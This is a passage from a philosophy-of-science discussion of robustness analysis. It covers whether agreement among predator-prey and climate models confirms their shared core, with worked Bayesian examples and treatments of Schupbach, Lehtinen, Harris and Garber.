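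Lehtinen concedes that the coincidence argument does not automatically carry over to models, and that the condition fails when modellers show that a result is robust, but he denies that an incremental gain requires it. In the example above, the first success raises the probability that the core alone produces *R* from 0.40 to 0.69, and the second raises it to 0.88. The first success makes the second more likely because it makes the core more likely to be responsible. For Lehtinen, a derivation is informative if it shows that *R* does not need some false assumption that might have been responsible for it, and it is more informative the more the modeller suspected that assumption.

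This increases confidence that *R* depends on the core, but the increase can be small. For high confidence, Lehtinen requires that every assumption in the models be either true or shown to be unnecessary for *R*, a condition he calls absolute independence. Unlike Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's absolute robustness, it does not require modellers to replace every false assumption with a true one.

Even absolute independence can mislead a modeller who overlooks what her alternative models have in common. An ecologist who tries only values below 0.1 for *c*, the harm that predators do each other, may find that her result doesn't depend on any particular one of them. If *c* is really 0.2, Lehtinen could reply that all her models share the false assumption that *c* is below 0.1, but the ecologist has no reason to notice it.

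### How many independent models a set is worth

When models produce numerical estimates, we can calculate how much shared error reduces the value of their agreement. Models often have a common ancestry, because modelling groups borrow equations and code from one another. Suppose that *n* models estimate the same quantity, that their errors average zero and have the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of the error in their average is then

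σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*.

For *m* independent models it would be σ²/*m*. The two are equal when *m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), which is the effective number of models. For 20 models it falls quickly:

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1 |

Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps when their errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.3, a hundred models are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones, which is already close to the maximum of 1/0.3 for any number of models. If each model is typically wrong by 1 degree, the average of 20 models is typically wrong by 0.22 degrees if they are independent, but by 0.58 degrees if the correlation is 0.3. Adding models can never bring the error in the correlated case below 0.55 degrees.

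The formula uses the correlation between the models' errors, which modellers can estimate only by comparing earlier estimates with what happened. The spread of the models' answers can't reveal this correlation, because an error common to all 20 shifts every answer equally and leaves the spread unchanged. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, also warns against judging independence by how different the models look. Two climate models that are similar overall but treat clouds differently may cover more of the relevant uncertainty than two that differ only in ways that hardly matter.

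None of this measures how well a proof supports its conclusion. A result either follows from the assumptions or it doesn't, so there is no error of the kind that averaging could reduce. Similarity between models is useful here, because a modeller testing whether a predator–prey result depends on the assumption about crowding needs two models that share every other assumption. The general proof of the Volterra principle covers infinitely many models, and it would be pointless to ask how many independent models they count as. Shared error matters for derivations mainly when someone may have made a mistake, for example when several groups run the same faulty program.

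### Schupbach's account

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), Jonah Schupbach abandoned the appeal to independence. He argued that agreement confirms a hypothesis when each new way of obtaining the result rules out a rival explanation of the earlier agreement.

His main example is the motion that Robert Brown saw in 1827 in particles from the pollen of *Clarkia pulchella*. These particles were unusually large and cylindrical, so their shape might have explained the motion. Brown tried differently shaped particles from other plants, and they moved too. A vital force in living matter might also have been responsible, so he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and saw the same motion. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. By the time Perrin reviewed this work, experiments had ruled out many rival explanations, and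 he concluded that the motion came from movements within the liquid.

These experiments were far from independent. Brown's tests on different pollens used the same liquid and the same way of suspending the particles, so a fault in one would probably have affected the others. Schupbach points out that the experiments still differed in which explanations they could rule out. Testing a second kind of pollen could rule out the peculiar shape of the first as the cause, and testing a piece of rock could rule out a vital force. On his account, a tenth kind of pollen would add little, because it could not rule out a vital force.

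He defines diversity relative to a hypothesis *H* and its rivals. Ways of obtaining a result are diverse to the extent that their successes can be ordered so that each one discriminates between *H* and some rival that the earlier ones did not rule out. A success discriminates between *H* and a rival *H*′ if *H* would explain it well, while *H*′ would have explained a failure to obtain the result well.

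To make this precise, Schupbach uses a measure of how well a hypothesis *h* explains a piece of evidence *e*, which he had developed with Jan Sprenger:

ε(*e*, *h*) = (P(*h* | *e*) − P(*h* | not *e*)) / (P(*h* | *e*) + P(*h* | not *e*)).

It runs from −1, when *h* guarantees that *e* is false, to 1, when *h* guarantees that *e* is true. At 0, *h* makes no difference to *e*. When a condition appears after a vertical bar, as in ε(*e*, *h* | *p*), every probability also assumes *p*. Let *R*ₖ mean that a scientist has obtained the result in the *k*th way, and let *E* stand for all the successes up to *R*ₙ₋₁. A new success must meet five conditions:

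- Past detections: the scientist already knows *E*.
- Success: *H* and *H*′ each explain *E* to some degree, so ε(*E*, *H*) > 0 and ε(*E*, *H*′) > 0.
- Competition: either *H* and *H*′ cannot both be true, so P(*H* and *H*′) = 0, or *H* no longer helps to explain *E* once she accepts *H*′, so ε(*E*, *H* | *H*′) ≤ 0.
- Discrimination: given *E*, *H* would strongly explain success in the new way and *H*′ would strongly explain failure, so ε(*R*ₙ, *H* | *E*) ≈ 1 and ε(not *R*ₙ, *H*′ | *E*) ≈ 1.
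- New detection: she obtains the result in the new way, and so learns *R*ₙ.

Schupbach proves from success and discrimination that the new success is almost certain if *H* is true and almost impossible if *H*′ is true. Learning *R*ₙ therefore all but eliminates *H*′. If *H* and *H*′ exclude each other, this always raises the probability of *H*. Let *h*, *h*′ and *k* be the probabilities that *H*, *H*′ or neither is true once the scientist knows *E*, and let *q* be the chance of the new success if neither is true. By Schupbach's result, the probability of *H* then rises from *h* to about *h*/(*h* + *kq*).

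Suppose that someone in Brown's position assigns probabilities of 0.2 to movements within the liquid, 0.5 to a vital force and 0.3 to all other explanations, treating these as mutually exclusive, and thinks powdered rock has an even chance of moving if one of the other explanations is true. When the rock moves, the probability of movements within the liquid rises to 0.57. Ruling out the vital force raises this probability less if the vital force was less plausible to begin with. If it had started at 0.1 and the other explanations at 0.7, the probability of movements within the liquid would have risen only to 0.36.

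A vital force and movements in the liquid could both exist, and Schupbach treats this kind of case separately. In such a case, a rival weakens *H* by explaining the evidence so well that *H* has nothing left to explain. Suppose that, given *E*, the rival has a probability of 0.6, and *H* has a probability of 0.1 if the rival is true and 0.5 if it is false. *H* then has an overall probability of 0.26. Once the new success eliminates the rival, this rises to 0.5, provided that the success does not otherwise count against *H*. Schupbach argues that confirmation is typical in this kind of case, though not automatic.

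### Applying the account to models

Schupbach believes the account works equally well for models. In the predator–prey case, the rival explanations are that one or another unrealistic assumption produces the Volterra principle. An ecologist who suspects the assumption that prey never crowd one another can derive the principle from a model with crowding. If she suspects the assumption that predators have unlimited appetites, she can use a model that limits them.

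All three of Weisberg's models assume that predators do not directly harm each other, so on this account the models do not rule out the possibility that this assumption explains their agreement. A fourth model with the same assumption would not help rule out that possibility, however different it was in other ways.

In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Lehtinen objects that Schupbach's theorem assumes the next success is nearly certain if *H* is true. He argues that a modeller could be so sure only if she already expected that changing the next assumption would make no difference. She would then learn almost nothing from the derivation, so the theorem would apply only to trivial cases.

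This goes too far as a general criticism. The success has to be nearly certain only if *H* is true, and the modeller may doubt *H*. In the powdered rock example, seeing the rock move was certain if there were movements within the liquid, but the overall chance of seeing it move was only 0.35. Similarly, if *H* is the claim that the core produces the result whatever the predators' appetite, *H* guarantees success when their appetite is limited. The derivation is informative because the ecologist didn't know whether *H* was true.

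Lehtinen's objection has more force if *H* is a robust theorem with an "other things equal" clause. Such a theorem allows that a new auxiliary assumption may interfere, so it doesn't make the next success nearly certain. Near-certainty would have to come from a belief that the new assumption is harmless.

Lehtinen suggests that Schupbach's proof might hold under a weaker assumption. By Bayes's theorem, the new success raises the probability of *H* whenever it is more likely given *H* than it is overall. Suppose *H* starts at 0.2, *H*′ at 0.5 and the other explanations at 0.3, and the success has a probability of 0.8 given *H*, 0.1 given *H*′ and 0.5 given the others. The probability of *H* would then rise to 0.44. But if *H*′ started at 0.1 and the other explanations at 0.7, and these made the success certain, the probability of *H* would fall slightly, to 0.18. So when *H* does not make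 the success nearly certain, a modeller also has to consider how well the remaining explanations predict it.

### Winsberg's climate example and Harris's objection

Eric Winsberg applied Schupbach's account to climate science in his 2018 book *Philosophy and Climate Science*. In *What does robustness teach us in climate science* (2021), he argues that an explanatory account of robustness makes the best sense of varied evidence about the climate.

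His example in the book, which Harris quotes at length, is a simulation in which equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, exceeds 2 °C. One explanation is that the real sensitivity exceeds 2 °C. Another is that the simulation divides the atmosphere into cells that are too large. Modellers can test this by repeatedly halving the cell size to see whether the result persists. The result might also come from the simplified formulas, called parameterizations, that the simulation uses for clouds, which are too small for it to calculate directly. Modellers can try a different parameterization.

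Harris objects that the real sensitivity does not by itself explain why a model yields a figure above 2 °C. Brown's grains moved because of what was happening in the water, but a model's result comes from its equations. To explain the result by a fact about the climate, we must also assume that the model is a good guide to that fact, just as a person's weight explains the reading on a scale only if the scale works.

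The best candidate for *H* is therefore the conjunction that the sensitivity exceeds 2 °C and that both models are adequate for finding this out, and not by luck. *H* excludes luck because a model can be right by accident. For example, a model of a drug might wrongly assume that the liver breaks it down, when the kidneys do, and still predict the right concentration in the blood.

Harris argues that no suitable pair of *H* and *H*′ exists when the models make incompatible assumptions about the target and the hypothesis to be confirmed is that a model's result holds in that target. She does not rule out other uses of Schupbach's account, such as applying it to Brown's experiments, or deny that agreement among such models could confirm the hypothesis in some other way.

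Her argument considers three states of belief about two incompatible cloud formulas:

- The modeller thinks that at most one of the models can be adequate other than by luck. *H* then has a probability of zero.
- She thinks that the difference between the formulas is irrelevant, so that both models are adequate or neither is. She must then expect them to give the same result, and no rival predicts that the second will fail.
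- She doesn't know whether the difference matters. Harris says that she is then unsure which of the other two states she should be in, and since Schupbach's conditions fail in both, they fail here too.

The conclusion about the uncertain modeller does not follow. *H* has zero probability if she is sure that the difference matters, and the rival has zero probability if she is sure that it doesn't. If she is unsure, both can have positive probabilities, and the second model can help her choose between them.

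Suppose she gives even odds that the difference matters. If it doesn't, the second model will certainly give the same result as the first, and if it does, the chance that they agree is 0.3. When the models agree, her probability that the difference doesn't matter rises from 0.5 to 0.77. Suppose she also thinks that the sensitivity exceeds 2 °C with probability 0.9 if the result does not depend on the cloud formula, and 0.6 if it does. Her probability for the claim about the climate then rises from 0.75 to 0.83.

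The gain depends on the difference between 0.9 and 0.6, which in turn depends on her reasons for trusting the rest of the models. If she had no such reasons, both figures might be 0.6, and the agreement would leave her probability at 0.6. Harris is therefore right that agreement among models is not by itself evidence about the climate, but her argument does not show that Schupbach's conditions can never be met in such cases.

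Harris reports Ryan O'Loughlin's practical objection that real climate models differ in so many ways at once that scientists cannot isolate a single rival explanation for each new model to rule out. Winsberg's example changes one part at a time, but most collections of climate models were not built that way.

Harris also describes a case in which agreement confirms a claim even though no single explanation accounts for all of the agreement. Exactly one person in a room saw a murder, and a detective doesn't know who. Suppose there are five people and four equally likely suspects, the witness tells the truth, and everyone else picks a suspect at random. If the first person names a certain suspect, the probability that he is guilty rises from 0.25 to 0.40. If the first three people name him, it is 0.70, and if all five do, it is 1. The probability rises because the witness is increasingly likely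 to be among those who named him, whatever reasons the others had. This is again an argument by cases, and it works because the detective knows that someone in the room saw the murder. A modeller would similarly need grounds for believing that her set of models contains an adequate one.

### A check for rival explanations

A modeller can use Schupbach's idea without calculating explanatory power. She lists the explanations that would produce the same agreement if the result were false of the target, and then asks whether any of her models would have failed to yield the result if that explanation were correct. Four rivals are common enough to check every time:

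| Rival explanation | What would eliminate it |
|---|---|
| All the models share an idealization that produces the result | A model that replaces the idealization with alternatives covering the plausible range, or a proof that does not use it |
| The models share code that contains a mistake | A program that someone else writes from the equations, or a calculation by hand |
| Modellers tuned all the models to the same data | The same result after tuning to different data, or with parameters that come from separate measurements |
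| Someone selected the models because they agree | A full record of the models tried, or a list fixed before anyone knew their results |

Shared idealizations are the hardest to notice, because modellers in one field may all take them for granted. Kuorikoski and colleagues cite Wimsatt's example of several evolutionary models that gave the same result, that selection between groups of organisms has no effect. Wimsatt argued that this result came from an implicit reductionist bias in all the models.

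Tuning can make models agree even when their equations differ. If every group adjusts its model's parameters until the model reproduces the same temperature record, their agreement on that record is unsurprising, and any error in the record may affect all the models. Agreement on a different quantity is more informative, but the adjustments may have influenced that quantity too.

Selective reporting can make weak agreement look impressive. Suppose that models of a certain kind yield a result half the time, regardless of whether it is true. Four models chosen in advance would have a 1 in 16 chance of all yielding it. But a modeller who tries 12 has about a 93 per cent chance of finding at least four that yield it. If she publishes only four of those, her readers see the same agreement as if she had chosen four in advance and all had yielded the result.

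Shared code is not a serious alternative explanation of the agreement among the three predator–prey models, because anyone can check the algebra by hand. Tuning is not one either, because the proof holds for any positive parameter values that allow both species to survive. Selection cannot undermine the proof, although it could mislead someone who took these three models as typical of all predator–prey models. The remaining alternative explanation is the models' shared assumption that predators do not harm one another, and the effect on the prey depends on that assumption.

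## Whether a derivation can raise a probability

An ecologist who proves something about pesticides in a predator–prey model has not observed anything new about any orchard. McLoone, Orzack and Sober generalize this objection in *The epistemic status of derivational robustness* (2025). Lehtinen reports their view that accounts that rely on "conditioning on tautologies", which could not have been false, fail to show that anyone learns anything from agreement among models.

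### Why a logical truth seems to change nothing

Let *L* be the statement that a particular model implies the result *R*, for example that a general pesticide increases the prey in the model with crowding. If *L* is true, it is a truth of mathematics, and standard probability theory gives every such truth a probability of 1. The probability of *R* given *L* is then

P(*R* | *L*) = P(*R* and *L*)/P(*L*) = P(*R*),

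so learning *L* leaves the probability of *R* where it was.

The odds form of Bayes' theorem leads to the same conclusion. Learning *L* multiplies the odds on *R* by P(*L* | *R*)/P(*L* | not *R*). The algebra comes out the same whether spraying increases or reduces the pests in an orchard, so both probabilities are 1 and their ratio is 1. The odds therefore stay the same however many such derivations there are.

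This goes further than the 1993 argument, on which agreement could still establish a result if one of the models was true. Even in that case, a reasoner who satisfies the standard theory learns nothing from a derivation. If she knew that one of her models was true, and all of them implied *R*, she was certain of *R* before anyone derived it.

Scientists generally think that several kinds of evidence support a hypothesis better than the same amount of one kind, and Bayesians, who represent degrees of belief as probabilities, have tried to explain why. Some philosophers had earlier treated robustness as a case of varied evidence and claimed that robustness analysis confirms by the same argument. In *The Elusive Basis of Inferential Robustness*, Justus examined several representations of robustness analysis, with particular attention to complex models of ecosystems and the global climate, and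 criticized this claim. He nevertheless thought that the "overwhelming pessimism" about robustness at the time might do some good.

The calculation with *L* shows one difficulty for any such argument. Variety strengthens evidence only if each item is itself evidence, and a derivation with a ratio of 1 is not evidence. A defender of confirmation by robustness therefore has to explain how a derivation can have a ratio other than 1, or find another role for the derivation.

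### Logical omniscience and Garber's proposal

The objection depends on an idealization about the reasoner. Standard probability theory describes someone who already knows every logical consequence of what she believes, which philosophers call logical omniscience. The usual argument for this idealization is about bets. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.9 to the claim that 1,000,003 is prime. She should be willing to pay 10 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the number is not prime. But 1,000,003 is prime, so she loses her 10 cents in every possible state of the world. Beliefs are coherent if they never lead to guaranteed losses like this, so coherence seems to require certainty about every truth of logic and mathematics.

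Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), called it absurd to require a rational person to know every logical truth. He thought that not knowing the smallest prime above a million was no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. He also argued that this idealization distorts how scientists learn from observations. His main example, taken from the philosopher Clark Glymour, was Einstein's theory of gravity. Astronomers had known for more than half a century that the point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein found that his new equations accounted for the extra shift, and his confidence in them rose. Yet he was already certain of the shift, and evidence with a probability of 1 cannot change the probability of anything else.

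Garber's answer was that Einstein had learned that his theory implied the shift. To represent this, Garber needed to let a reasoner be uncertain about an implication without being incoherent. He proposed that Bayesians stop trying to describe a "scientific robot" with one language for all of science, and instead describe something more like a pocket calculator, into which a scientist enters only the statements that matter to her current problem. One of these statements can be "the theory *h* implies the observation *e*". The calculator treats it as a unit with no internal structure, just as it treats *h* and *e*.

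The possible states of the world are then all the ways of marking these units true or false. In some of them, "*h* implies *e*" is false, so a bet against it no longer loses in every state that the calculator recognizes. Garber added one requirement to give the word "implies" some of its ordinary meaning:

P(*e* | *h* and "*h* implies *e*") = 1.

Someone who is sure of a theory and sure that it implies *e* must also be sure of *e*. A reasoner can provably meet this requirement and remain uncertain about nearly every implication.

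He gave a numerical example in which *e* is already certain, while *h* and the implication each have a probability of 0.4:

| | *h* implies *e* | *h* does not imply *e* |
|---|---|---|
| *h* is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| *h* is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

When the scientist discovers that *h* implies *e*, only the cases in the first column remain possible. The probability of *h* rises from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, although she has observed nothing new.

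This refutes the claim that a logical discovery can never change a coherent person's beliefs about the world, provided that coherence is relative to her problem. It does not show that the discovery must raise a probability. If the first column contained 0.16 and 0.24, and the second 0.24 and 0.36, the discovery would leave the probability of *h* at 0.4. With 0.1 and 0.3 in the first column and 0.3 in both cells of the second, it would lower that probability to 0.25. All three sets of numbers satisfy Garber's requirement. He acknowledged that to explain an actual case, one would have to show that the scientist had been uncertain about the implication and that, given her earlier beliefs, discovering it should raise her confidence.

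Einstein's derivation connected his theory to an established observation, the shift in Mercury's orbit. Robustness analysis often lacks such an observation. An ecologist who wants to predict what spraying will do to her orchard, for example, hasn't yet seen the result. She can use Garber's method to represent what she learns from a derivation, but she needs something else to connect it to the orchard, such as evidence that the core is present there.

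### Lehtinen's two rules

Garber left open which way a derivation should move a modeller's beliefs. Lehtinen (2026) answers this question for robustness with two rules about the assumptions in a model. Let *X* be any such assumption:

- The derivational confirmation rule: if a modeller derives *R* from a set of assumptions that includes *X*, and nobody has derived it from exactly that set before, P(*R* | *X*) goes up.
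- The derivational disconfirmation rule: if she derives *R* from a set that does not include *X*, P(*R* | *X*) goes down. If *X* is one of the assumptions that modellers had used to derive *R* in the same family of models, the probability that *X* is needed falls to zero.

Lehtinen presents the rules as the kind of non-standard approach that McLoone, Orzack and Sober had invited. He agrees with them that a logically omniscient modeller would learn nothing from robustness, because she would already know all the results. His rules apply only to modellers who are not logically omniscient.

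He illustrates these rules with the Volterra principle. An early derivation uses the core and three auxiliary assumptions: that prey cannot take cover, that the growth of the predator population does not depend on its density, and that the pesticide affects both species proportionally. A modeller then lets the prey take cover and derives the principle again. The disconfirmation rule implies that the assumption about cover is not needed. The confirmation rule implies that the core is more likely to be needed, but so are the other two auxiliaries, because both derivations use them.

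The rules correctly raise the probability for the other two auxiliaries. Once the modeller has shown that the result doesn't depend on one auxiliary, she should be more suspicious of those she hasn't examined. One of them is the assumption that predators do one another no direct harm (*c* = 0), and the pesticide's effect on the prey does reverse when *c* is large enough.

But the disconfirmation rule covers only the exact assumption the modeller dropped. If she derives the increase in prey with *c* set to 0.05, the result no longer depends on *c* being zero, but it still requires *c* to be less than the capture rate *a*. Her new model meets this condition only implicitly, and Lehtinen's rules apply only to assumptions the modeller has identified.

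### Preconditions and irrelevant additions

The rules apply only under two conditions. First, nobody already knows that one of the assumptions implies *R* by itself. If the modeller knew that the core alone implied *R*, she would learn nothing from changing the other assumptions. Second, at least one auxiliary assumption that she thought might be needed turns out to be unnecessary. If she replaces only assumptions she already considered harmless, her confidence in the core should hardly change.

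Without such limits, the confirmation rule would confirm far too much. A modeller could add the assumption that the moon is made of green cheese to a predator–prey model. The larger set would still imply everything the smaller one did, and nobody would have used it before, so the rule would increase her confidence in both the core and the assumption about the moon. Lehtinen blocks this with the disconfirmation rule. The modeller has already derived *R* without the assumption about the moon, so she knows she doesn't need it. He supports this with the philosopher Schurz's condition that confirmation of a set of assumptions passes to one of them only if that one is necessary for making the evidence likely.

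The disconfirmation rule covers the cheese, but the second precondition prevents the core from gaining support. Adding an assumption does not show that any of the old ones is unnecessary, so the derivation should leave her confidence in the core unchanged.

Lehtinen also argues that critics of robustness rely on the confirmation rule themselves. Harris objected to the independence condition because one derivation of *R* from a core should make a modeller expect another. According to Lehtinen, her argument requires accepting that a derivation can raise confidence in the core's role. This seems right, but it shows only that both sides accept that a derivation can change beliefs about models.

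Lehtinen claims no more than this at this stage. He uses the term "non-empirical confirmation" for a rise in P(*R* | *C*), where *C* is the core. To reach empirical confirmation, he relies on observations that bear on other parts of the models.

### What P(*R* | *C*) means

In ordinary probability theory, P(*R* | *C*) is the probability that *R* is true, supposing that *C* is. Lehtinen cannot use this meaning throughout, because his rules also assign values to P(*R* | *A*) where *A* is an auxiliary that the modeller knows to be false, and the ordinary definition would divide by the probability of *A*, which is zero. He therefore thinks the most natural interpretation is how likely the assumption is to be necessary for deriving *R*. He also says that when a modeller later assesses observations, she can interpret P(*R* | *C*) almost in the ordinary way.

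One of Lehtinen's own examples shows that these quantities differ. When Schelling built his checkerboard, racist city planning was already one explanation of segregation. Lehtinen says that deriving segregation without such planning lowers the probability of segregation given such planning, though it does not rule out that planning contributes. If he means that planning is less likely to be necessary for segregation, he is right. But showing that mild preferences can also segregate a checkerboard does not make a city with racist planning any less likely to be segregated.

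An assumption in the core can also be necessary for a result without making it likely. Oxygen is necessary for a fire, for example, but most rooms that contain oxygen are not on fire. In the predator–prey model with *c* at 0.2, predators still eat prey and depend on them, but the pesticide reduces the prey. An ecologist might be certain that this relationship is necessary for the Volterra principle and still have little reason to expect more pests after spraying.

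To predict what will happen in her orchard, the modeller needs to know how far the core is *sufficient* for the result. Eliminating auxiliary assumptions bears on this, because the fewer other assumptions a result needs, the closer the core comes to being sufficient for it. But she should state her claim about sufficiency separately and give it its own probability. She can then use ordinary probability theory, as long as she follows Garber in allowing for uncertainty about what her assumptions imply.

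### A worked example

Suppose an ecologist has one predator–prey model in which a pesticide increases the prey population. She suspects that this result may come from the model's false assumption that predators never become full. She assigns a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis that the model's core produces the result and 0.5 to the hypothesis that this assumption does.

She now replaces the assumption with one that limits the predators' appetites. If the core produces the result, the new model will certainly yield it too. If the suspect assumption was responsible, she thinks there is still a 0.2 chance that the replacement happens to give the same result. Her overall probability of success is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6. If the result survives, the probability that the core produces it rises to

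0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83.

If the result had disappeared, that probability would have fallen to zero. She had thought it would disappear with probability 0.4, so the derivation was a real test of her belief.

So far, the example concerns only models. To apply it to the orchard, suppose that she has surveyed the orchard and thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the core is present there, whatever the mathematics shows. Suppose also that spraying will increase the pests if and only if the core is present and does produce the result. Before the derivation, the probability that spraying will increase the pests was 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. Afterwards, it is 0.3 × 0.83, or about 0.25.

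The size of the rise depends on what she knows about the orchard:

| Probability that the core is present | Result in the orchard, before | Result in the orchard, after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

If she is certain that the core is absent, she learns nothing about the orchard from the derivation, though she learns just as much about the models. The gain is also smaller if something other than the core could make the pests increase. If the pests had a 0.3 chance of increasing whenever the core did not make them increase, the same derivation would raise the probability of an increase from about 0.41 to 0.48.

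The gain also depends on the 0.2 chance that the replacement would preserve the result even if the core were not responsible. If that chance were 0.6, success would raise the probability that the core is responsible only from 0.5 to 0.63. If the ecologist had picked the replacement because she knew it would preserve the result, the chance would be 1 and she would have learned nothing.

She may also suspect more than one assumption of producing the result. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.5 to the core being responsible, 0.25 to the assumption about appetites, and 0.25 to the assumption that predators do not harm one another. If the result survives when she changes only the predators' appetites, the probability for the core rises to 0.63, but the probability for the untested assumption about harm also rises, from 0.25 to 0.31. This agrees with Lehtinen's confirmation rule. The probability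 of the result in the orchard rises only from 0.15 to 0.19.

Suppose she then replaces the second suspect assumption as well, again with a 0.2 chance that the result survives if that assumption was responsible for it. If the result does survive, the core's probability rises from 0.63 to 0.83, a larger gain than the first derivation gave. Lehtinen expects each further demonstration of robustness to add less than the one before. That must be true eventually, since no probability can exceed 1, but early on the gain depends on how suspect the remaining assumptions are, so a modeller should test the most suspect one first.

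### Which side the example favours

The ecologist's probability for a claim about the orchard rises from 0.15 to 0.25 without any new observation, so the example supports Lehtinen's view that a derivation can raise such a probability. The example assumes that she was uncertain what the core implies and that she had some reason to think the core is present in the orchard. A critic who insists on logical omniscience rejects the first assumption, but no actual modeller knows everything that her assumptions imply.

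The earlier argument from the odds also needs this idealization, because the ecologist's beliefs about the algebra and her orchard are connected through the core, even though the orchard has no influence on the algebra. If she learned that spraying will increase the pests, she would conclude that the core is present and produces the result, and she would be certain that her next derivation would succeed. If she learned that the pests will not increase, she would give success a probability of only about 0.53. For her, a successful derivation is therefore about 1.9 times as likely if the result is true of the orchard as if it is false, whereas the argument requires a ratio of 1.

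Similarly, a shopkeeper can add up her receipts and find that she spent more than she thought. The receipts already contained that information. Adding them up cannot correct for a receipt that is missing or forged.

McLoone, Orzack and Sober are right about where the support for the result comes from. If the core produces the result, a logically omniscient ecologist with the same survey would have given the pests a 0.3 chance of increasing from the start. Each successful derivation brings the real ecologist closer to that figure, but none can raise her probability above it, because the example assumes she has no other route to the result. A thousand more models would leave her at 0.3 or just below, while another day in the orchard, counting what the predators eat and how they die, could raise her probability to 0.8.

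It is also odd to measure confirmation by how much a derivation changes someone's mind. A mathematician who saw at once that the core was responsible would get no confirmation from the second model, while a beginner might get a great deal. Garber met a similar problem with old evidence. Mercury's orbit no longer increases a physicist's confidence in Einstein's theory once she has absorbed the argument, but it remains good evidence for the theory. He suggested that this is because it would have raised her confidence if she had not known about the orbit.

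For an ecologist reporting her finding, the rise from 0.15 to 0.25 is less useful than the two probabilities behind it. If she reports that the core produces the result with a probability of 0.83 and is present in the orchard with a probability of 0.3, a colleague who knows the orchard better can replace the second number and keep the first.

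## Tracing observations to the disputed claim

The ecologist can count the pests in her orchard, but nobody can yet measure the Earth's average surface temperature in 2080. Climate models agree that it will be higher than today's if greenhouse gas emissions continue. Empirical support for this forecast has to come through assumptions it shares with claims we can already check by observation. Philosophers call this indirect confirmation, and it is the strongest route from agreement among models to a claim about the world.

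### Support by way of a theory

*Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* illustrates the idea with a 1991 example from Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin. The theory of continental drift implies that the climate at any place on land has changed over its history, and also that the magnetic poles have changed position. In the 1950s scientists found streaks in the ocean floor's lava that ran in different directions depending on when the lava had erupted, as if it had lined up with the poles of its time. The streaks support the claim about the poles and therefore the theory of drift. They therefore also support the claim about past climates, even though that claim by itself implies nothing about lava.

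Samir Okasha objected in 1997 that this reasoning would support any absurd claim added to the theory. Lehtinen answers this as he did the green cheese example in the predator–prey model, by holding that evidence supports only the parts of a theory needed to derive that evidence.

With continental drift, it is obvious which assumption the observations support, because the others are trivial or well established, such as that volcanoes sometimes erupt. A climate model has thousands of assumptions, many of them false, and no single theory implies its results. The core that the models share has to take the theory's place, so modellers must first find out whether that core produces the results.

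### The chain in a climate model

The core in this case is that people are adding greenhouse gases to the atmosphere, and that these gases absorb some of the heat the surface gives off. The auxiliary assumptions include simplified formulas for clouds and turbulence. From all of these together, a model yields a figure for past warming, which scientists can compare with temperature records, and a forecast, which they can't check yet. Support for the forecast has to pass through three links:

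1. The records support the model's result about past warming.
2. That result supports the core, to the extent that the core produced it.
3. The core supports the forecast, to the extent that the core produced the forecast as well.

Further derivations can strengthen the second and third links but not the first, which depends on thermometers and on how scientists average their readings. If greenhouse gases produce a model's past warming but a faulty cloud formula produces its forecast, the temperature records have no bearing on the forecast. This is less likely to be the case if a second model with a different cloud formula produces both the past warming and the forecast.

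Lehtinen emphasizes that both results have to be robust. Suppose that modellers run one model only up to the present and another up to 2100. The result about past warming then doesn't depend on either model's cloud formula, but the forecast may still depend on the second model's. The modellers can rule this out by running the first model to 2100 too.

To see how the links combine, suppose that someone is undecided about the core and gives it a probability of 0.5. If the core produces the models' past warming, she thinks the observed warming had a probability of 0.9 if the core is true and 0.3 if it is false. She uses the same two figures for the forecast if the core produces the forecast. If something else in the models is responsible for either result, she gives that result a probability of 0.6 whether or not the core is true. She treats these questions as independent of each other, so she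 gives the forecast a probability of 0.6 before she looks at the records. Afterwards, it depends on how sure she is of the second and third links:

| Probability that the core produces past warming in the models | Probability that it produces the forecast | Probability of the forecast, given the records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

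The records raise the forecast's probability by 0.15 times the product of the two probabilities on the left, so the increase is small if either one is low. More derivations can move her closer to 0.75 but not past it. Without the records, she would stay at 0.6 no matter how many models produced the forecast.

A failed prediction can also bear on the disputed claim through the assumptions behind both. Lehtinen (2016), in *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness*, discusses the climate models behind the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). These models reproduced past warming but underestimated how fast Arctic summer sea ice would melt. This error counted against their forecast of warming only if the same assumptions produced both. By the 2013 report, about a quarter of the models got the melting right. They had new atmosphere and ice components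 but still reproduced past warming and produced the same forecast. This suggests that the old components caused the error and that the forecast didn't depend on them.

The inference is uncertain because the components of a climate model affect one another, and the new ones may work only with certain others. To rule this out, modellers would have to test every combination. With two versions of each of 30 components, that would take more than a billion runs. Lehtinen admits that in practice they can test far fewer.

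### Which observations gain from agreement

Elisabeth Lloyd's *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (2015) draws on more than temperature records. Lloyd counts evidence for the core, the auxiliary assumptions, the models' results, and the relationship between the core and those results. For example, scientists have measured carbon dioxide emissions, and they can compare the models with observations of rainfall and the height at which air stops cooling. Lloyd calls agreement among models with such varied support "model robustness", and argues that this agreement confirms the models.

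Much of this support would exist even if there were only one model. Lehtinen therefore asks what the agreement adds, and gives a different answer for each kind of evidence:

| Evidence for | What it supports more strongly because of the agreement |
|---|---|
| The core | Past warming and the forecast, if each is robust |
| An auxiliary that all the models keep | The results that all the models yield |
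| An auxiliary that some models drop | Nothing |
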